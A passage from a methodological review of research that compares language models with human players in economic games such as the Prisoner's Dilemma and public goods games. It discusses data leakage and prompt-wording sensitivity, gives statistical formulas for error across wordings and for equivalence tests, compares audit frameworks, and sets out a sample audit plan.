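| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.091 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 0.096 |

Llama's cooperation rates rise and fall across the games much as people's do, and they predict people's rates better than the equilibrium does. Llama's rate in a given game typically differs from the human rate by about 18 percentage points (the square root of 0.031), compared with about 31 for the equilibrium. Qwen's play was closer to the equilibrium than to people's.

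The fit took a lot of work on the prompts. When Llama had to answer with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared fully only after the researchers asked it to compare the payoffs step by step and used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic. They chose the versions of these prompts that produced the most cooperation in the 21 games, out of 121, where cooperating with a defector pays at least as much as defecting on a cooperator. They reasoned that cooperation is the only sensible choice in those games. But people also cooperate most there, so the tuning pulled the models towards the human pattern in those games, and the fit in the other 100 is better evidence. The headline result also comes from the best of three models.

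The human results appeared in 2016, before any of these models existed. Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that the models reproduce them from memory. The first is that models trained on similar text played very differently, but this is a weak reason because one model may have memorised more than another. The second is that no model could have memorised human results for their new games, which people have never played. They created these 320 games by extending both variable payoffs to the range from 0 to 20, and they registered the design of a human experiment to compare Llama's predictions with those of the equilibrium. That experiment would be a proper test, but until someone runs it, the new games provide no evidence that Llama predicts how people play.

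The equilibrium is also an easy rival to beat. The original experimenters found that most of their participants followed one of four simple rules:

| Rule | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Cooperate only if it can't leave you behind the other player | 30% |
| Avoid the worst possible payoff | 21% |
| Aim for the best possible payoff | 20% |
| Always cooperate | 17% |

The other 12% showed no consistent pattern. If we assume they tossed a coin, this mixture gives an average cooperation rate of 47% over the 121 games, closer to the human 48% than Llama's 40%. The comparison is unfair to Llama because the experimenters derived the rules from the same human data, but it would be fair on the new games. In a game where cooperating with a defector pays 2 and defecting on a cooperator pays 4, the researchers' equilibrium calculation predicts that everyone cooperates, while the four rules predict 43%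 cooperation. Llama played almost at random in that part of the range. If about half of people cooperated, Llama would match them much better than the equilibrium does, but this wouldn't show that it predicts people better than the four rules do.

### Blue, yellow and a change of partner

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) compared five small open models with people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt never named the game, and it called cooperation "blue" and defection "yellow". In one condition, the model played 100 rounds against the same partner and saw the history. In the other, it was told that its opponent would change from round to round. The human data come from a 2022 study by Montero-Porras and colleagues.

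| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon also stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 cooperated more when partners changed. People cooperated about half as often with changing partners, presumably because a player who will never meet the same partner again can't reward or punish them. None of the models showed a drop that large.

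The change of partner shifted Phi's cooperation rate in the opposite direction from people's. The combined rates hide this difference, since Phi cooperated in 39% of decisions across the two conditions and people in 42%. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's rate with a fixed partner as relatively close to the human rate, although it is only half as high.

The disguise is imperfect because blue and yellow are the colours that Montero-Porras and colleagues used with people, so the prompt's colours would match any description of their experiment in a model's training data. The human data also predate the models, so the study can't rule out leakage by date. The printed prompt always lists blue first, so a model that tends to choose the first option would look like a cooperator. Each model played only one run of 100 rounds per condition, without a significance test, so Gemma's fall of 5 points could easily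 be chance. The gap between people's 28.5% and the rates near 90 or 100% is much too wide to dismiss as chance, though the order of the colours might have contributed to it.

Comparing several conditions is useful even when the game isn't disguised. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) takes its human data from an experiment that varied how long a Prisoner's Dilemma would last. People cooperated in about 10% of decisions when there was a single round, in 21% when they knew there would be exactly four rounds, and in 38% when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, which also makes four rounds on average. To resemble people, a model has to reproduce these differences as well as the overall level. The paper's six models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1, also cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they adjusted less to changes in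 the game than people did.

By one summary measure, the models looked fairly human at Rock–Paper–Scissors, since the previous result significantly affected the next move for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. Zheng and colleagues then had both people and models play against simple programs. One program repeats its move whenever it loses, so a player who has beaten it once can keep winning by playing the same move again. People beat this program by an average of 6.4 rounds, while the models lost to it by the same margin. Another program responds to a loss by switching to the move that beats the one it just played. The models beat this program by 4.5 rounds, compared with 2.0 for people. The models could evidently exploit a pattern, but not the same patterns as people.

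### Close in the first round, far off in the last

In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, the human benchmark for contributions falls from 50% of the endowment in the first round to 15% in the tenth. Eight of eleven models were within his 10-point margin of the benchmark in the first round, and none were in the tenth. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the beginning, including Llama 3.1, which rose from 55% to 97%. Three didn't change, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less.

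Contributing half is also easy for a model. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in both the first and the last round, so it matched the human starting point without responding to anything that happened in the game.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, none of the twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50% of decisions. Ten cooperated in 73% or more, with R1-Distill the lowest of these, and the other two cooperated in 7% and 0%. In three models, cooperation declined over the rounds, as it does in people.

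Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions in experiments with people, but here too the models differed. The option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment.

Some simple programs matched human play better than the language models did. In the public goods game, the contributions of a program that responds to what the others gave fell from 48% to 7% of the endowment, much like people's. Another program, which learns to repeat whatever has earned it more, cooperated in 42% of its Prisoner's Dilemma decisions, which is within the human range. Neither program was trained on text, so a program can match a human average without leakage, and also without being a good model of people. The learning program,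 for example, lowered its contributions by only 3 points in the public goods game.

Bin Tareaf made his analysis plan public about three hours before the first run, so he couldn't adjust the margins to suit the results. The plan couldn't protect against leakage the way a forecast registered before people play can, because the human results had been in print for years. The benchmarks also describe a narrow group, mostly university students in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that misses them may still resemble other people. Some of the benchmarks rest on a single experiment.

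### If the models aren't copying, are they reasoning?

These mismatches count against the simple explanation that the models copy human results. Falling contributions and the benefit of punishment are standard findings in public goods research, so a model that copied those findings should have shown both.

They don't show that the models had never read the results. When Gao and colleagues let GPT-4 consult the original article on the 11–20 game, it still failed to reproduce the human distribution. A model that knows what a group did still has to reproduce it one choice at a time. In a public goods game, for example, a single agent would have to turn a known group average into its own contribution for each round. A model may also recall that people start by contributing about half of their endowment but not what they do in later rounds, which would produce the pattern that Bin Tareaf found.

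The mismatches also don't show that the models reason from the payoffs. A player maximizing its own points should contribute nothing in the last round, yet most of the models moved towards contributing everything. They may have been maximizing the group's points, which rise with every contribution. They may also have drifted towards the choice that sounds generous, regardless of its payoff. Qwen3-32B did end at zero, but it could have either calculated that textbook answer or recalled it.

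Changing the return on contributions would help to separate these possibilities. If each point in the pool returned 0.2 points to every player instead of 0.4, the group would get back only 0.8 points for each point it put in. A model whose choices depended on the group's total would stop contributing, while one that chose whichever option sounded generous would continue.

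## How many wordings, runs and models a conclusion needs

Running the same prompt more times reduces the error in a cooperation rate that comes from the model's partly random choice of words, but not the error that comes from the choice of prompt. Yet researchers usually judge how far to trust the rate by the number of runs.

### Why thirty runs can be worth little more than one

Suppose a researcher wants the average cooperation rate over all reasonable wordings of a game. They write P wordings and complete R runs of each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is:

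standard error = √(σ²_wording ÷ P + σ²_run ÷ (P × R))

Here σ_run is the standard deviation across runs of the same wording, and σ_wording is the standard deviation across the true averages of different wordings.

Take a wording spread of 0.15 and a run spread of 0.10, or 15 and 10 percentage points. Thirty runs of one wording seem to give a standard error of 0.10 ÷ √30 = 0.018. That calculation leaves out the first term of the formula. The full standard error is √(0.0225 + 0.0003), or about 0.15, so the 95% interval reaches about 30 points either side of the estimate and not 4. The same thirty runs go much further when the researcher divides them among several wordings:

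| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15.1 points |
| 3 | 10 | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 3 | 5.1 points |
| 30 | 1 | 3.3 points |

A million runs of one wording would still leave an error of 15 points. Lowering the temperature makes the runs more alike, so the apparent error shrinks, but the error from the wording remains.

A spread of 15 points between wordings is not extreme. Across the three persona layouts that Ye and colleagues tested, the spread was about 4 points for DeepSeek, 21 for Gemini, and more than 40 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, although three layouts allow only a crude estimate.

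A researcher who uses ten wordings but treats the thirty runs as independent would get a standard error of 3.3 points instead of 5.1. The correct method is to average the runs of each wording, then divide the standard deviation of those ten averages by √10. A researcher who uses only one wording cannot estimate how much results vary between wordings.

### Whether the wordings are a fair sample

The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample of those the conclusion is meant to cover. Such a sample is hard to get because nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts. Researchers usually edit one original, so their variants resemble each other and understate the spread. If ten wordings are five pairs of near-duplicates, the standard error is about 7 points. A researcher who searches for wordings that break the result will overstate the spread.

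One partial remedy is to list the prompt features that could vary and test a random sample of their combinations. For example, three persona layouts, two orders of the options, four history formats and five phrasings of the rules make 120 prompts. Testing ten of these, chosen at random, would support a conclusion about the 120, though not about every possible wording. The sample would also include prompts that differ in several features at once, which researchers miss when they change one feature at a time.

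### Reporting the result under every wording

An average over several wordings can be far from the result for every one of them. For example, GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 98%, 97% and 23% of decisions under the three persona layouts, an average of 73%.

Social scientists use the specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described in 2020, to show how results vary with choices in data analysis, such as which participants to exclude. The researcher runs every reasonable version of the analysis, sorts the results by size and shows which choices produced each one. The method also works for prompts, and Ye and colleagues mention it as a precedent for their own audits.

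The table shows an invented example in which a model plays either the same partner in every round or a new partner each round. The effect is the difference between the model's cooperation rates in these two conditions.

| Persona layout | Option listed first | New partners | Same partner | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | Defect | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Bullets | Cooperate | 22% | 39% | 17 points |
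| Table | Defect | 41% | 60% | 19 points |
| Prose | Defect | 48% | 70% | 22 points |
| Table | Cooperate | 60% | 83% | 23 points |
| Prose | Cooperate | 71% | 96% | 25 points |

These results would support the claim that the model cooperates more when it keeps the same partner, but not any claim about how often it cooperates, since its rate with new partners ranges from 5 to 71%. The effect is smallest where cooperation is close to zero, so the wording there may be keeping cooperation too low for the effect to show.

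Using the same wordings in both conditions also makes the effect easier to estimate than the level, because a wording that raises both rates equally doesn't change the difference:

standard error of the effect = √(σ²_effect ÷ P + 2σ²_run ÷ (P × R))

Here σ_effect is the spread of the true effect across wordings, and R is the number of runs of each wording in each condition. If σ_effect is only 5 points, ten wordings with three runs in each condition give a standard error of 3 points.

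Bin Tareaf similarly reports, for each model, both how far the average moves across the changed prompts and the share of prompts in which an effect known from people keeps its direction. Qwen3-32B's contributions to the common pool fell over the rounds, as people's do, under every wording change, but they did so in only half of the versions that changed the content or set-up. The share measures only direction, so it would stay the same even if an effect shrank almost to nothing.

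### Testing for stability

A difference that isn't significant can still be large, as Gemini's was with different history formats. Significance can also change between analyses, as it did for the second simulation by Ye and colleagues, in which 100 agents post about AI regulation on a social network. The outcome measured is how much agents interact with others who share their view. In the May paper, making agents more active had no significant effect with GPT-5.2, but showing them ten posts instead of five did. In the October analysis, which corrected for multiple comparisons, activity had a significant effect with the same model and the number of posts did not. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat the null result for activity in May as evidence of stability, and the May paper warned that such results don't prove robustness.

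An equivalence test is designed to show stability. In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes that two wordings give the same rate and checks whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, they assume that the rates differ by at least a margin chosen beforehand, and the data have to contradict that. The variant could be too high or too low, so there are two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Passing both amounts to having the whole 90% confidence interval inside the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the two kinds of test can disagree in either direction:

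| Observed difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | −9 to 17 | Not significant | Fails |
| 1 | 3 | −4 to 6 | Not significant | Passes |
| 5 | 2 | 2 to 8 | Significant | Passes |
| 15 | 3 | 10 to 20 | Significant | Fails |

The third row is a real but unimportant difference. The first is a failure to measure precisely enough.

Showing that two wordings are equivalent within a small margin takes many runs. If scores have a spread of 10 points across runs and each wording is run ten times, the 90% interval for the difference in averages extends about 7 points either side. The wordings would then fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points even if their averages were identical. When the wordings really are equivalent, an 80% chance of passing requires about 70 runs of each with a margin of 5 points, or about 18 with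 a margin of 10.

It is therefore tempting to choose a wide margin, which is another reason to set the margin in advance. Bin Tareaf compared models with people using margins of 5% of the sum at stake for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 7% for a trust game and 10% for contributions to the common pool.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers who test many wordings one at a time have to correct for the number of comparisons, which in Bin Tareaf's study was 182. He uses Holm's correction, as do Ye and colleagues in their October analysis. The researcher sorts the p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, from smallest to largest. With 182 comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 182, or about 0.0003, the next below 0.05 ÷ 181, and so on. The first comparison that misses its threshold and all those after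 it count as not significant.

After the correction, small samples can rarely show which wordings matter. With three runs of each of two prompts, the exact rank test that Bin Tareaf uses can't give a p-value below 0.10, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate the groups completely (2 ÷ 20 = 0.10). A comparison needs at least eight runs of each prompt to pass the first step of Holm's correction for 182 comparisons. Ten wordings with three runs each are therefore a good design for estimating an average, but they are unlikely to reveal which wording changes it.

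A single comparison chosen in advance, such as the average effect over all wordings, needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Neither does a claim that every wording passes an equivalence test, because each extra wording adds another test that must be passed.

### Models, versions and settings

Choosing a model introduces the same kind of error as choosing a wording, and often more of it. In Bin Tareaf's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard deviation between models was 36 points. If his twelve models were a random sample of all models, the standard error of their average would be about 10 points, and that of a four-model average would be 18, however many runs each model completed. But seven of the twelve are versions of Qwen, so they aren't a random sample. Reporting each model separately is usually more informative than averaging them.

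If an effect appears in all four models that a researcher tests, as many as half of all models could still lack it without making that result very surprising, even if the four were a random sample. With twelve out of twelve, that share falls to about a fifth. Testing only one model can also miss an effect. In the social network simulation, changing how many past rounds the agents remembered had a significant effect with three models but not with GPT-5.2.

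A name like Qwen or DeepSeek doesn't identify a model well enough. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of decisions and its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, in 100%. In a results table by Ye and colleagues, the DeepSeek column covers V3.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and V4 Flash in the social network, so it doesn't show how one model behaves in both.

The sampling temperature also varies. Ye and colleagues used 0.3, while Bin Tareaf used 0.7 and tested 0.3 as one of his changes. He also ran four of his models in compressed form, with parameters stored less precisely to save memory, and recorded this for each model.

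A useful report therefore gives the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the settings, the full prompts, the share of unreadable answers and the result under every wording, including those that undermined the finding. Complete transcripts are worth publishing too. Bin Tareaf did not discover that list order was helping his agents agree on a name until he compared the transcripts with the summary statistics.

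### The audit card and the three tiers

Researchers also need a rule for turning these results into a claim of the right strength. With the audit card that Ye and colleagues propose, the work has five steps:

1. State the claim and what would have to stay the same for it to hold.
2. List the features to change, and say which are relevant to the claim.
3. Register the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria before looking at any results.
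4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Call the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

Under the card, the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably is implementation-sensitive, because it depends on the persona's layout. The claim that like-minded agents cluster on the social network is scope-limited. When the network started with few links between like-minded agents, 46% of interactions were within the same group, compared with about 54% when it started with more. The similarity of linked users is a real feature of social networks, so the claim can stand if it specifies the starting level. Ye and colleagues didn't call any of their claims robust, and they acknowledge that they did not register these audits in advance.

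They also want the audit to be stricter for more ambitious claims. An exploratory result should at least not depend on a single prompt, run or model. A claim about why something happens needs more checks, and a claim meant to guide policy needs the most.

SILICA has fixed thresholds instead, arranged in three tiers:

| Tier | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | The finding holds with the baseline prompt in at least one model |
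| 2, robust | It also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the changed prompts in three model families, and reversed payoffs don't overturn it |
| 3, transferable | It also passes an equivalence test against the human result, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in people |

Only the formation of conventions reached the second tier, and nothing reached the third. It barely qualified, because the seven models that met the 80% requirement came from exactly three families, and two of these, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, are successive generations from one developer. The finding also had to hold in the game that rewards different names, and that game is doubtful evidence for it. Bin Tareaf did not include the tiers in the plan he published before the runs, so readers can't rule out that the results influenced where he set the thresholds.

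The two procedures can give different impressions of the same finding. GPT-5.2's high cooperation with a prose persona would qualify for the first tier, which requires only one model and one prompt, but the card would show that it depends on layout. The card has a more serious gap, because none of its steps tests for data leakage. A model that recalls a famous result may do so under every wording, and the result could then count as robust on the card. The tiers include reversed payoffs, but they count relevant and irrelevant changes alike, so a finding that reasonably depends on what the players know can fail the 80% requirement. A good plan would take the relevance judgements and registered margins from the card and the altered payoffs from SILICA.

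### Is it worth the cost?

Audits of this kind are rare. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of social behaviour with language models, including a few economic games. They concluded that none included the necessary sensitivity analysis and that most relied on a single run. A few had varied a prompt or a persona, so the first conclusion depends on the reviewers' judgement of how much analysis is necessary. In fifteen studies, the only evidence of realism was subjective judgement, such as whether the agents seemed believable. The search dates from March 2025, before either of the procedures above appeared.

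Larooij and Törnberg blame the cost of running the models, which is also a common objection to audits. Ye and colleagues reply that modest claims need only modest audits, that researchers can concentrate on the features most likely to affect their claim, and that other teams can fill the gaps if each team reports what it left untested. The second reply is the weak one, because researchers can't always tell in advance which features matter; few would have guessed, for example, that bullet points could lower cooperation by 75 points.

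In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) agree that testing every combination is infeasible. They suggest making a sequence of small comparisons and recording for each the hypothesis, what varies, what stays fixed and which result would count as evidence. A team could begin by running many wordings once or twice each, then study the most troublesome ones with new runs, because some wordings will look extreme in the first round by chance.

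Ten wordings with three runs each take as many runs as one wording with thirty, so the objection about cost is partly mistaken. Using more wordings only adds the work of writing and checking the prompts. Testing more models and more versions of a game costs more, though small models like Bin Tareaf's keep the cost low.

Another objection is that every method is sensitive to something. Survey results depend on how the questions are phrased, and the results of older computer simulations depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues accept this but answer that other fields have routines for dealing with it, such as specification curves, while research with simulated agents has no shared standard. This seems right, and the sensitivity of other methods is no reason to leave it unmeasured in simulated agents.

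### An audit plan for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that one specific version of a model cooperates at least 10 points more when it keeps the same partner than when it gets a new partner each round, and that it does so because a partner it will meet again can retaliate. The researcher sets the 10-point threshold before the first run.

Each run lasts ten rounds, but the prompt doesn't say which is the last. In one condition, two copies of the model play each other throughout. In the other, a fresh copy with no memory of earlier rounds replaces the partner every time, and the prompt explains this. The researcher counts only the moves of the player who stays. They run both conditions in three versions of the game, because different explanations predict an effect in different versions:

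| Version | Response to the payoffs | Recalled advice about repeated dilemmas | "Same partner" sounds friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text, usual payoffs | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| New story and action labels, usual payoffs | Effect | No effect, if the disguise works | Effect |
| Familiar text, mutual defection pays 4 | No effect | Effect | Effect |

With the payoffs of the last version, a lasting partner is no longer a reason to cooperate.

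To decide how many wordings to use, the researcher assumes a standard deviation of 10 points between runs of the same wording, and the same for the effect across wordings. Twelve wordings with three runs in each condition would then give the effect a standard error of 3.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a large effect but not to show that one is absent, because a model with no effect would pass the equivalence test in the last version only about 60% of the time. With 24 wordings, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the chance of passing rises to about 95%. The plan therefore needs 432 runs (24 wordings × 3 runs × 2 conditions × 3 versions).

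The researcher draws the wordings at random from combinations of persona layout, option order, history format and phrasing, and has someone else check that each one keeps the original's information. The researcher also runs a short pilot, excluded from the results, to check whether the model cooperates with everybody in every round, since a model that does so could not show the effect. In separate sessions, the researcher asks the model to name the disguised game and to give the payoff for mutual defection in the altered game. If the model names the disguised game, the disguise has failed. If it gets the payoff wrong, an effect in the altered game could come from misreading rather than recall.

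The researcher also registers how to interpret each outcome:

- The claim holds if the 95% interval is entirely above 10 points in the first two versions and the 90% interval is entirely within 10 points of zero in the last.
- If the effect survives the altered payoffs but disappears with the disguise, the model is probably recalling advice. The researcher can then say only that it cooperates more with lasting partners in games it recognises.
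- If the effect appears in all three versions, retaliation doesn't explain it, and the description of the partner needs its own test.
- If the effect depends on persona layout or option order, the claim is implementation-sensitive, even if the average is above 10 points.
- If the intervals are too wide to decide, the result is inconclusive, and more wordings will help more than extra runs of the same ones.

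The researcher could extend the claim to other models by repeating the plan with models from several developers and reporting a verdict for each. They would need human participants to play the same versions to extend it to people, including the version in which mutual defection pays 4, for which a model is less likely to have a published average to recall.
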